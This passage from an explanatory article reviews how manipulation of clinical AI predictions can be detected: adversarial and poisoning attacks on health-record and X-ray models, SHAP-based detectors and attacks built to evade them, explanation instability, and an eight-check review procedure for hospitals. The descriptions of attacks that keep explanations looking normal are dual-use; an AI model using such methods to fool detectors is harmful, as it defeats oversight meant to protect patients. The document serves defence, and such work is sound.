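The 77% and 88% that the paper presents as its main results come from different detectors. The detector that reached 77% on intensive-care records had to be trained on the same kind of attack. The 88% on X-rays came from anomaly detection, which still worked on an unfamiliar alteration, whereas the detectors that had been almost perfect fell to near chance. On health records, anomaly detection did no better than the older method, and on the second set it did clearly worse. Watson and Al Moubayed explain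 that the attack they used on records disturbs the attributions less than the attacks on images do. This is a problem for administrators because they would mostly be reviewing scores computed from records.

All of these figures are for software, which compares the pattern of an X-ray's tens of thousands of SHAP values with what it has learned from a large collection of genuine images. A reviewer sees those values as a single heatmap. A person may be able to see some of the difference, since the published examples show the important pixels clustered around the chest in the original X-rays and scattered in the altered ones. But those examples appear side by side, and nobody tested whether a person could identify an altered X-ray from its heatmap alone.

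Watson and Al Moubayed also report that the detector was more likely to wrongly label an X-ray as altered if it showed an enlarged heart. Such X-rays made up 29% of the dataset but 40% of the detector's errors. If a hospital held every flagged image, patients with an enlarged heart would face more than their share of delays.

Manipulation can also leave a trace in the ranked lists of factors that accompany risk scores. Samuel Zachary Karikari altered inputs to three models, for diabetes, heart disease and stroke, while keeping the values clinically plausible. The heart disease and stroke models were logistic regressions, like the invented readmission model. Successful attacks exploited the inputs that were easiest to change, regardless of their overall importance to the model. They also shifted the SHAP attributions, and in the diabetes model this changed which factor clinicians would see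 at the top of the list.

A reviewer would see only the altered list, though, and the abstract doesn't report how often a person or a program could have recognised it. Software that pulled extreme values back within set limits before the model used them stopped attacks that had pushed the linear models' inputs to their limits, but it failed completely against many small changes spread across the diabetes model's inputs. The strongest protection in the study was training the models on altered examples, which stopped every attack Karikari tried and took place before any reviewer saw a prediction.

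*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, published in 2024, compared the SHAP values of altered and unaltered records in three datasets, one of them from intensive care. The comparison covered the four inputs that mattered most on average. Karikari's finding suggests that watching only these four could miss some attacks, because an attacker who picks whichever inputs are easiest to change may leave them alone. In some cases, though, even records that the attack had changed only slightly stood out as anomalous.

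### Detectors facing an informed attacker

The attacks in Watson and Al Moubayed's tests were designed to fool the diagnostic model without accounting for the detector. The paper leaves attacks that also try to keep the SHAP values normal to future work. This is a large gap, since anyone who knows that a hospital checks explanations has a reason to make them look normal. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, had already built a SHAP-based detector for everyday photographs and handwritten digits. It was highly accurate against several attacks, but they wrote that attackers still had the advantage over defenders in general.

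Later work outside medicine shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on its settings. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-tested AmI, an explanation-based detector with excellent published results, against a well-known attack. The attack succeeded in 4,264 of 6,705 attempts, and AmI could not detect the altered images at its default setting. The paper concludes that the earlier results depended on fine-tuning one setting and calls for a systematic way to choose it. A hospital that does not know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing that setting.

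*PASA* (2024) tested a detector against attacks designed to evade it. The detector, also called PASA, measures how sensitive a model's prediction and attributions are to small changes in the input. The attacker tried to keep the wrong prediction while making both the attributions and the model's output resemble those of an unaltered image. Every detector in the comparison, including PASA, scored considerably lower than before. PASA remained competitive with the others because the attacker's two goals conflict. An image that produces a wrong prediction tends to produce attributions that fit that prediction, and forcing the attributions back to normal can undo the wrong prediction.

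Karikari similarly found that, once the defences were in place, it was very difficult to control both the clinical models' predictions and the explanations for them. He attributes this partly to the requirement that the values stay clinically plausible.

These results support a modest role for explanation-based detection. It makes an informed attacker's job harder, and some attempts will leave traces that software can find. But it doesn't help with the false haemoglobin result, where the explanation looks normal without any effort by the attacker.

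### How much explanations change when nobody has interfered

A strange explanation is useful as a warning only if sound cases rarely produce one, which depends on how stable explanations are. In recent tests, explanations were unstable both when the method was rerun and when the input changed slightly. Most of these tests covered ordinary variation rather than attacks.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied what happens when SHAP is run again on the same prediction. Computing an input's SHAP value exactly means testing every combination of the other inputs, which is 128 combinations for a model with 8 inputs and more than 500 million for one with 30. Most software therefore uses a random sample of combinations and background patients, and a different sample can give different attributions for the same patient, model and prediction.

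In the invented readmission model, for example, haemoglobin (+0.6) ranks above length of stay (+0.4) in the true record. If the software instead draws a background set whose average stay is 4 days rather than 5 and whose average haemoglobin is 11.4 rather than 12, length of stay gets 0.1 × (9 − 4) = +0.5 and haemoglobin gets −0.2 × (9 − 11.4) = +0.48. Length of stay now ranks above haemoglobin, although the patient's risk is still 62% and each list is correct for its own background set.

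In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a model confidently classifies a loan applicant as high-risk. One run gives savings, employment history and loan length as the main reasons. Another gives the applicant's current account, existing credit and credit history. Because the two lists have no factor in common, a reviewer who received the second after seeing the first might well suspect tampering.

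They measured this kind of disagreement on three datasets: 45,960 income records, 988 credit records and 392 diabetes records. One measure compares the sets of top factors. If one run lists factors A, B and C and another lists A, B and D, they share two of four factors, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A distance of 0 means the same top factors and 1 means none in common. By this measure, disagreement often approached the level expected from a model of random shuffling. A more common measure, which adds up the differences in the attributions themselves, made the same explanations look stable. Reviewers see the order of the factors, which small numerical differences can change when attributions are nearly equal.

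In the diabetes data, the factors ranked third to fifth were nearly tied and often changed places, so a surprising factor in third place is very weak evidence of manipulation. In the income data, even the top factors were unstable. Most of the disagreement in the two smaller datasets came from retraining the model, while in the income data more came from SHAP itself. A hospital that retrains on a few hundred patients should therefore expect explanations to change between model versions, which makes such a change a weaker sign of poisoning.

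Hwang and colleagues looked separately at predictions above 90% or below 10% and found that high confidence offered little protection. Attributions for these predictions varied less from run to run, but they were also smaller, so minor changes could still reorder them.

SHAP explanations can also be unstable when the input changes slightly. *OpenXAI* (2022) scored SHAP on how much the explanation changes relative to the change in the input, using a logarithmic scale where lower is better. On heart disease data, SHAP scored 9.6 for a logistic regression, better than random explanations at 11.8. For a neural network on the same data, it scored 16.8, worse than random. A hospital therefore cannot assume that SHAP will be as stable on its own model as on someone else's. *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) also reports that small, realistic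 changes can cause large shifts in attributions, though its four datasets come from fairness research, not medicine.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) compared ten explanation methods on skin photographs, children's chest X-rays and retinal scans. It tested them against ordinary faults, which were reduced contrast, quality loss from JPEG compression, and speckle noise from sensors or electronics. It also tested them against manipulation, using changes too faint to see that altered the explanation's heatmap but left the prediction the same.

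The table shows the similarity between the heatmaps from before and after each change to the skin images, where 1 means identical. ResNet50 and ViT are image models, and the names before them are explanation methods.

| Explanation method and model | Manipulation | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
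| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, ViT | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

With SmoothGrad, manipulation changed the heatmap by almost exactly the same amount as poor image quality did. With AttnLRP, every ordinary fault changed it more than manipulation did. Grad-CAM++ was the only method with which manipulation stood out from all three ordinary faults, as a reviewer would want. The comparison is rough, because Repetto and colleagues did not match the strength of the deliberate changes to that of the ordinary ones, and they manipulated only 100 images per method. Even so, it shows that a hospital can't assume a changed heatmap means an attack.

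Reduced contrast is the most informative of the ordinary faults because it hardly affected the models. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, but its SmoothGrad heatmaps had a similarity of only 0.62. Compression and speckle noise cut its accuracy to 0.77 and 0.73, so some of those heatmaps probably changed because the predictions did. In those cases, an odd heatmap might indicate a real problem with the image, but the cause would be a fault in the equipment or the file rather than manipulation.

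A low pixel-based similarity score does not always mean the highlighted area has moved. Repetto and colleagues also used a score that compares regions instead of single pixels. For a simple method called Saliency on ResNet50, pixel-based similarity after manipulation was 0.29, but regional agreement was 0.75. A clinician who checks only whether the heatmap covers the lesion might notice little difference. The researchers did not ask clinicians, so their results don't show which score better reflects what a reviewer would notice.

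### How strong is the evidence from one strange explanation?

A strange explanation raises the chance of manipulation only as far as it is more common in manipulated cases than in sound ones:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of manipulated cases that look strange ÷ share of sound cases that look strange)

Unstable explanations increase the share of unaltered images that are flagged, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of manipulation. The best result for anomaly detection was 88%, on X-rays. If that rate applies equally to altered and unaltered images, an alarm multiplies the odds that an image is altered by 88 ÷ 12, or about 7. If 1 X-ray in 1,000 is altered, a set of 10,000 would contain 10 altered X-rays. The software would flag about 9 of them, along with about 1,200 unaltered ones, so the chance that a flagged X-ray is altered would be about 7 in 1,000.

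A person reading a single heatmap or ranked list has less information than that software. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases is manipulated, and explanations look strange to a reviewer in 60% of manipulated cases and 30% of sound ones. A strange explanation would then raise the chance of manipulation to about 2 in 1,000, while an ordinary-looking one would lower it only to about 0.6 in 1,000. Attackers can also make the explanations themselves misleading, as Alkan and colleagues note, so a reassuring explanation may deserve even less weight.

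A strange explanation is not a reliable sign of an ordinary error either. Watson and Al Moubayed note that when a model misreads a genuine image, its SHAP values stay much closer to the normal pattern than they do after an attack. Many ordinary errors will therefore come with explanations that look normal. An odd factor alone does not justify an accusation of manipulation, or even much confidence that the prediction is wrong, but a reviewer still has good reason to look up its source, because doing so takes little effort and may settle the matter.

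Hospitals can make it easier to judge whether an explanation is unusual by reducing the influence of chance on its ranking. Earlier work that Hwang and colleagues review recommends using larger background sets or averaging explanations over many runs. Using the same random draw every time would make the ranking repeat exactly, but it would only hide how much the ranking varies between draws.

A reviewer also needs to know what is normal for similar patients. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a display that shows doctors this. Its example is a man whom a model classifies as sick with a score of 0.565. For each input, a plot shows his SHAP value as a red dot and the values for similar patients as blue dots. These patients are men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160. A line through the blue dots roughly shows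 how an input such as age affects the prediction. If the red dot lies far from the others, the doctor can see that it is unusual without remembering hundreds of earlier cases.

Such a display could help reveal manipulation that disturbs the attributions, provided the similar patients' data is sound. It would not expose the false haemoglobin result, because the attribution for the false value of 13 follows the same formula as every other patient's haemoglobin attribution in the readmission model, −0.2 × (haemoglobin − 12).

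## What should the reviewer check before releasing a prediction?

A reviewer can't tell that the patient's haemoglobin was falsified by asking whether the explanation makes sense, because the explanations for the false and true values both do. With the false value, earlier admissions and a long stay raise the risk and a good blood count lowers it slightly, as a clinician would expect, so a reviewer who asks this question will probably release the prediction.

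To answer the question, the reviewer compares the explanation with their own expectations, not with the patient's data or the model's calculation. This favours any explanation that looks plausible, including one that an attacker has made to look normal, and counts against correct explanations for unusual patients. A plausible explanation can also stop a reviewer from looking further. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and considered whether the result made sense only when something seemed off. Nothing seems off in the false haemoglobin case, so the reviewer has to check the data every time. Surprise at an explanation is still a good reason to hold a prediction, but the reviewer needs more than a lack of surprise to release it.

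The procedure below replaces that single question with eight checks. Software can run most of checks 2 to 7 while the prediction is in the queue, but the reviewer should not see the results until check 1 is finished.

| Check | What it compares | Can expose | Misses | Who does it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge first | The reviewer's own view with the prediction | A score that does not fit the patient | Faults in a record the reviewer also relies on | Clinician; an administrator judges only whether the data is complete and current | Studies of ordinary errors, with mixed results |
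| 2. Match the inputs | Values the model used with their source systems | Altered, swapped or missing values | Values already false at the source | Software; an administrator follows up mismatches | Laboratory experience with mislabelled samples |
| 3. Look back | New values with the patient's earlier ones | Sudden, unlikely changes | Small or gradual changes; patients with no earlier results | Software; a clinician interprets flags | Laboratory studies and guidance |
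| 4. Add up | Average score plus attributions with the score | An edited score or explanation | False inputs and poisoned models | Software | Reasoning from how SHAP works |
| 5. Compare patients | Attributions with those of similar patients | Unusual weight on an input | False values that the model handles normally | Software; a clinician interprets flags | Reasoning, with some software tests on altered data |
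| 6. Run again | The stored score and explanation with new ones | Changed output; unstable explanations | Faults that are also present in the second run | Software | Reasoning, with tests of stability |
| 7. Version and log | The model in use with the approved one; edits with authorised changes | A swapped model; unexplained edits | A poisoned model that the hospital approved; edits outside the log | Administrator, with software | Published guidance |
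| 8. Decide and record | The results of checks 1 to 7 with the rules for release | Repeated faults, once someone reads the reasons together | Anything the other checks missed | Administrator for data faults, clinician for clinical doubts | Published guidance |

### Judging before seeing the score

In the readmission case, a clinician who has met the patient might write "three earlier admissions, nine days in hospital, anaemic: needs follow-up". The model's 43% is below the threshold for follow-up, so the clinician disagrees with the model and has a reason to hold the prediction. A clinician who knows the patient only from the falsified record might see a haemoglobin of 13 and agree with the model. Check 1 may therefore catch the fault, but only if the clinician has information that the attacker did not change.

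The best direct evidence on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer comes from X-rays of dogs. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight had to record their own first. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152 for the first.

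Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for radiologists who saw its answer immediately. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96%. These differences are small for a study of this size, and all the AI's mistakes were ordinary errors.

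The radiologists who judged first also revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI, and in disagreements they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital therefore can't assume that recording a judgement will make a reviewer investigate a disagreement with the AI. The procedure should require a hold or a second opinion whenever the judgement and the prediction would lead to different actions, however sure the reviewer feels.

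*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, gives less support to having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer. The doctors worked through written cases with a language model that offered diagnoses. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so its influence did little harm. The researchers measured general diagnostic performance and did not plant faults for the doctors to find.

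Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the language model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, followed what the doctor had already typed. In a verification layer, the software should lock the prediction before the reviewer enters a judgement, and keep that judgement from the model. Otherwise, the two may agree only because one has copied the other.

### Checking the data behind the score

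Check 2 catches the false haemoglobin value directly, because the model used 13 and the laboratory system has 9. The software must fetch the value from the laboratory system itself, since a discharge summary or another copy of the record may already contain the 13.

The check must also cover every input, because the false haemoglobin value comes last in the explanation. If a person has to check some values by hand, it is better to choose them by how little each would have to change to alter the decision than by their order in the explanation. This patient would reach the 50% threshold with a haemoglobin of 11.5 instead of 13, a stay of 12 days instead of 9, or four earlier admissions instead of three. All three values are therefore worth checking, including haemoglobin.

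Laboratories have long used a simpler form of matching, in which technicians compare two patient identifiers on an arriving specimen tube with those on the request. AHRQ PSNet's *Right patient wrong sample*, an article on a US government patient-safety site, reports that laboratories detect 85% of mislabelled specimens before they run the test and release a result, most of them through this check. That figure is for ordinary errors. Someone who falsifies a result would probably leave the patient's name and number alone, so the software also has to compare the value, unit, time and specimen number.

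Check 3 also has a laboratory counterpart, called a delta check. As *Delta checks* explains, software flags any result that differs from the patient's previous one by more than a set limit, and staff should then withhold the new result until they have reviewed it. Laboratories first used the method to find blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name.

Suppose the readmission patient's haemoglobin was 9.1 g/dL two days earlier. The false value of 13 would then be a rise of 3.9 g/dL, well above a limit of, say, 2 g/dL. One unit of transfused red cells usually raises haemoglobin by about 1 g/dL, so a real rise of this size would take around four units. A clinician can check the transfusion record and hold the prediction if no units are listed.

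Checks 2 and 3 each catch changes that the other misses. If the attacker had also changed the latest result in the laboratory system, the two copies would match and pass check 2, but check 3 would still flag the jump from 9.1. If the attacker had entered 11.6 instead of 13, the rise of 2.5 g/dL would pass check 3 with a limit of 3, but check 2 would still flag the mismatch with the laboratory result of 9. An attacker who entered 11.6 in the laboratory system itself would pass both checks with that limit, and the patient's predicted risk would fall just below 50%. A limit of 2 would flag this change, but tighter limits also flag more genuine changes.

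The delta check's main weakness is false alarms. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* (2020) found that the check performed poorly in children and warned that its many false flags could waste staff time and delay results. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning*, describe ordinary delta checks as labour-intensive and rarely able to catch every mix-up, and they developed a version that uses 22 routine blood measurements together. *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) describes a model that compares current and previous blood counts and is meant to handle the missing values that made earlier versions impractical. Both methods are designed to detect mixed-up samples, where many values change at once. Someone who changed only the haemoglobin value would leave less evidence,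 although the new value might conflict with the rest of the blood count.

A flagged change can have causes other than tampering. *Use of Delta Checks*, Yenice's slides on a 2016 laboratory guideline, lists several purposes for the method, including finding damaged samples, samples contaminated by a drip, and faults in the analysis. The patient may also have started to bleed, in which case the surprising value is true and the prediction is urgent. An administrator should therefore pass the flag to a clinician instead of deciding that the value is wrong.

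*Receiver Operator Characteristics (ROC) Analyses of Complete Blood Count (CBC) Delta* notes that laboratories can also use delta checks to release normal-looking results automatically. If a verification layer did the same, an attacker who knew the limit could stay within it and avoid review. Reviewers should therefore see a random sample of the cases that pass.

### Checking the score, the explanation and the model

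Check 4 does not catch the false haemoglobin value. The average and the attributions add up to the 43% on the screen because the model calculated that score from a haemoglobin of 13.

Checking that the attributions add up to the displayed score can catch a mismatch between the score and its explanation. Suppose someone had left the record alone but changed the displayed score from 62% to 43%. The attributions would still add up to log-odds of 0.5, which is 62%, so the reviewer would know that either the score or the explanation was wrong. Software should do this sum, because the figures may be in log-odds. The screen must also show the combined contribution of any inputs it doesn't list, because the top five factors from a model with 40 inputs will rarely add up to the score by themselves.

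The false value also passes Check 5, because its attribution is normal for a haemoglobin of 13. The check is better suited to finding inputs with unusual weight, but the choice of comparison group matters. In the earlier example of a poisoned model, haemoglobin has a weight of 0 for everyone. An anaemic patient's attribution of 0 would look normal beside those of other anaemic patients scored by the same model, and would stand out only beside explanations the hospital had saved from an earlier, sound version.

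In their guidance for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) suggest a related display that compares inputs rather than attributions. In their hypothetical example of an AI system for breast cancer, the screen highlights patients whose data is unusual compared with the model's training data. This warns the reviewer that the model may be unreliable for those patients. A haemoglobin of 13 is too common to trigger such a warning.

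The result of check 6 depends on where the software gets its data for the rerun. If it uses the stored inputs, it will return 43% again. That confirms that nobody has changed the score since the model produced it, but leaves the false haemoglobin in place. If it collects the inputs again from their source systems, it will retrieve the correct haemoglobin of 9 and return 62%. A hospital should do both reruns, because a difference between them suggests a problem with the data. If the stored score doesn't match the rerun on stored inputs, the problem is more likely to be in the output or the model.

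The model in the example should always give the same score for the same inputs, so even a small unexplained change in the score is a reason to hold the prediction. The reviewer should allow more variation in the explanation, since SHAP rankings can change by chance. The software should repeat the explanation with the same background patients and random draw to test for tampering, and with different draws to test for stability. For the stability test, it should show the reviewer which factors keep their rank. If the top factor changes from run to run, the reviewer should not base a decision on it.

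Check 7 is whether the approved model produced the score and whether anyone changed the record beforehand. In Dennstädt and colleagues' example, the hospital installs an update only after it has received the revised technical file and a specialist has read the new validation report. An administrator can confirm that the version attached to a prediction is the one that passed this process. The access log may also help trace the false haemoglobin value. If someone changed it in the hospital record, the log should show an edit after the laboratory sent the 9, but there may be no edit if the value changed while the data was moving between systems.

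### Release, hold or escalate

The reviewer needs rules for turning the results into a decision. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, proposes that a surgeon or pathologist should override an AI recommendation in any of these situations:

- the input data is of poor quality, or important data is missing
- the model's confidence is below a tested threshold
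- the recommendation conflicts with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals.

These criteria were not written to detect manipulation, and a false record that is complete and plausible would meet all of them. A verification layer needs stricter ones. The reviewer should hold the prediction if there is a mismatch in check 2, 4, 6 or 7, because two copies that should be identical differ. A flag in check 3 or 5, or a disagreement in check 1, needs clinical knowledge to resolve, so an administrator should escalate it. The reviewer should release a prediction only when every check is complete, and should treat a check as incomplete if its source system is unavailable.

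For the readmission patient, the administrator would hold the score and might write: "Model used haemoglobin 13. Laboratory system has 9, and 9.1 two days earlier. No transfusion recorded. Sent to ward doctor and data team." The administrator records the evidence without alleging tampering, since a typing mistake could have caused the same mismatch. Once the doctor has confirmed the true value, the software recalculates the risk as 62% and the discharge planner arranges follow-up.

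Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for cases where a correct judgement became incorrect. A hospital that recorded only the final decision could not tell whether the reviewer had agreed with the AI independently or deferred to it. Pan adds that hospitals should log what happened to the patient after each override, and return to standard care when the system fails.

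### When the explanation is a heatmap

A reviewer of an X-ray prediction can follow the same order, with some changes. For check 1, the reviewer reads the image before seeing the AI's answer or the heatmap. For check 2, software compares the image file with the original in the scanner's archive, and an administrator can confirm the patient, date and body part. For check 3, a clinician has to interpret earlier images. Check 4 usually doesn't apply, because the colours in most heatmaps do not add up to the score.

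The reviewer should also check whether the heatmap marks anatomy relevant to the finding. For fluid around the lung, the relevant area on an upright chest X-ray is usually the lower chest, where fluid can blunt the sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. A heatmap centred on a shoulder or a label in the corner is a reason to hold the prediction. The model may have been poisoned to respond to a small mark, or it may have learned to rely on the label by accident.

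A heatmap in the right place does not show that the finding is there, since it would also highlight a false tumour added to the image. Li and Wang warn that a plausible heatmap does not establish faithful reasoning. The clinician should therefore name the sign visible in the original image, such as a blunted angle, and not just agree with the location.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a display that encourages reviewers to check the image. They asked 56 doctors and medical students to judge whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that gave the place to look and the sign to look for, but no heatmap.

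When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without the card, but Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. The study supports giving reviewers a specific place and sign to check, but it does not show that they would recognise an altered X-ray, because the images were genuine.

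### When the explanation is a written rationale

For a written rationale, the reviewer should at a minimum check that each claim traces to a passage in the record. Software can confirm that a quotation exists and comes from the right patient and date. A clinician then has to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

An example from EviGen, the system that attaches quotations to its rationales, shows why the reviewer needs to check both that a quotation is accurate and that it supports the conclusion. EviGen predicts attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in a child and quotes a note that describes him as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning he was born at 32 weeks. The rationale then calls this "very preterm birth", a term the World Health Organization reserves for births before 32 weeks. Software that only matches text would pass the quotation because it is accurate. A clinician could notice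 that the note supports preterm birth but not very preterm birth.

A claim can also trace to a false passage, such as the falsified haemoglobin result. The reviewer has to check the number against the laboratory system, as in check 2.

The reviewer should search for at least one passage that could contradict the conclusion, because tracing the rationale's claims will not show what it left out. For example, a nurse may have written that the patient was pale and had started iron tablets, which would be unexpected with a haemoglobin of 13. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians to do similar "structured contradiction checks", form an independent opinion first, and pause when the AI conflicts with their bedside findings.

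Official guidance on AI scribes, programs that draft notes from consultations, leaves open much of what a reviewer should check. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that the documents agree that verification is needed but define it differently. One requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while another makes the clinician responsible for its quality and accuracy. A reviewer could meet the second standard by checking every sentence in a prediction's rationale, but to meet the first would also need to check whether the rationale leaves anything out.

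### Has anyone tested such a checklist?

There appears to be no published trial of this eight-step procedure or of a similar checklist for catching manipulated predictions. The closest test is a small study of ordinary image reading, *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen radiographers interpreted five bone and joint examinations with an AI heatmap, then interpreted the same five again with a checklist. The checklist covered soft tissue, bones, joints and other features of the image, as well as the AI's output.

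The checklist made no significant difference to accuracy or confidence. Eleven radiographers had the same score both times, and three did worse, with one falling from 80% to 40%. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist made some participants doubt correct answers. The AI agreed with the expert diagnosis in all five examinations because the researchers had chosen cases it got right. The study could therefore show the harm from extra doubt, but not whether a checklist helps people catch a wrong prediction.

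This procedure differs because most of its checks compare two records, and only a few require another opinion on the same image. That should cause less needless doubt, but nobody has shown that it does. A useful trial would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the procedure, and would include both ordinary errors and plausible false values, such as the haemoglobin of 13. It would also need enough correct predictions to measure how often the checks delay them.

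## Do reviewers notice manipulated medical data?

In most studies, radiologists who know that some images may be false find roughly half of the false ones and also reject some genuine ones. Without a warning, most notice nothing wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from radiologists looking at images without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would help them or how well an administrator would spot manipulation.

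### Why altered content is harder to catch than noise

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, distinguish between manipulations that change what a radiologist sees and those that don't. This difference matters at any stage where people verify a model's predictions. If faint noise makes a model report cancer on a healthy mammogram (a breast X-ray), the radiologist can't see the noise, but the breast still looks healthy, so the prediction and the image disagree. If someone has added a false tumour to the image, the model reports cancer and the radiologist sees it too. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to have less trouble with an image that someone has replaced entirely, because it may not fit the patient's history or earlier scans.

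A reviewer can catch the effect of noise only by reading the image independently and noticing that the prediction doesn't match, as when a radiologist sees no pneumonia on an X-ray. An administrator who can't read X-rays won't be able to do this. Even clinicians have difficulty checking risk scores, because nobody can look at a record and see that a patient's risk of readmission is 62% and not 43%.

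Zhou and colleagues did not test whether radiologists catch errors caused by noise. They assume that radiologists trust their own reading when the model disagrees, but people reviewing ordinary AI errors do not always do so.

*CT-GAN* (2019) gives direct evidence that altered scans can mislead both the model and the radiologist. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience read 80 lung CT scans without knowing that the researchers had added fake cancers to 30 of them and removed real cancers from 30 others. The table shows how many scans each radiologist diagnosed as showing cancer.

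| Reader | Cancer added (30 scans) | Cancer removed (30 scans) | Untouched, with cancer (10 scans) | Untouched, no cancer (10 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| AI model | 30 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The radiologists made only one mistake on the untouched scans and spent about ten minutes per scan, so carelessness and lack of skill don't explain the result. The AI model, which had won a million-dollar lung cancer diagnosis competition, made errors at nearly the same rate. A hospital that released predictions whenever the model and a radiologist agreed would have released nearly all of the false ones. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where a cancer had been.

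The researchers then told the radiologists about the manipulation and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists were 61% accurate at detecting added cancers and 39% accurate at detecting removed ones. They also labelled many genuine findings as fake and had little confidence in their answers. The paper suggests that a radiologist who expects to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion. One of the three did learn to recognise a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. The study had only three radiologists, so the exact percentages mean little.

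### Five radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested a diagnostic model and five radiologists separately. The model had correctly classified 363 genuine mammograms, but its diagnosis changed for the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer from the image changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one changed it in 209 of 319.

The radiologists all specialised in breast imaging, and one was still in specialist training. They looked at 436 mammograms, about half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They did not make a diagnosis or see the model's answer. After a training session, they judged 440 new images. The table gives the share of each kind of image that they identified correctly.

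| Reader | Years of experience | Altered, before training | Real, before training | Altered, after training | Real, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |
| Mean | | 46% | 83% | 49% | 78% |

Before training, the most experienced reader found the fewest altered images. Reader 4, who found the most, spent about 7 seconds on each image, while Reader 5 spent about 19 and found fewer. So a hospital can't assume that more senior or slower reviewers will catch more manipulation.

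In the training session, the radiologists studied 100 sets of pictures, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them, without further guidance. Afterwards, they detected an average of 3 percentage points more of the altered images but recognised 5 points fewer of the real ones.

Individual results varied widely around those averages. Reader 2 found many more altered images after training, but she also rejected so many more real ones that she seems to have become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. Reader 3 improved, gaining 16 points on altered images and losing 3 on real ones. Reader 5, the least experienced, got worse, and after training she was more likely to reject a real mammogram than an altered one. Zhou and colleagues still see promise in training, and guided lessons might work better than a set of pictures. Given these results,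 a hospital should test its reviewers after a course and measure false alarms as well as detection.

An earlier part of the experiment shows how easily suspicion produces false alarms. The radiologists judged 100 mammograms without knowing whether they were real, fake or a mixture. All 100 were real, but the radiologists recognised only 71% as real on average, and Reader 5 recognised 53%. Just beforehand, they had looked at 100 other images that they knew were real, so unfamiliarity with the reduced image size probably does not fully explain the errors.

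### Seventeen radiologists and the 41% figure

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published a study with more readers, *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, in *Radiology*, in March 2026. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract. Seventeen radiologists from six countries worked through 264 X-rays, half of them genuine, in three phases:

1. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT had produced 77 of the images. Seven of the 17, or 41%, reported without prompting that some images were AI-generated.
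2. The researchers told them about the fakes and asked them to sort the images into real and synthetic. They were right 75% of the time on average.
3. They sorted another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a different program, and were right 70% of the time.

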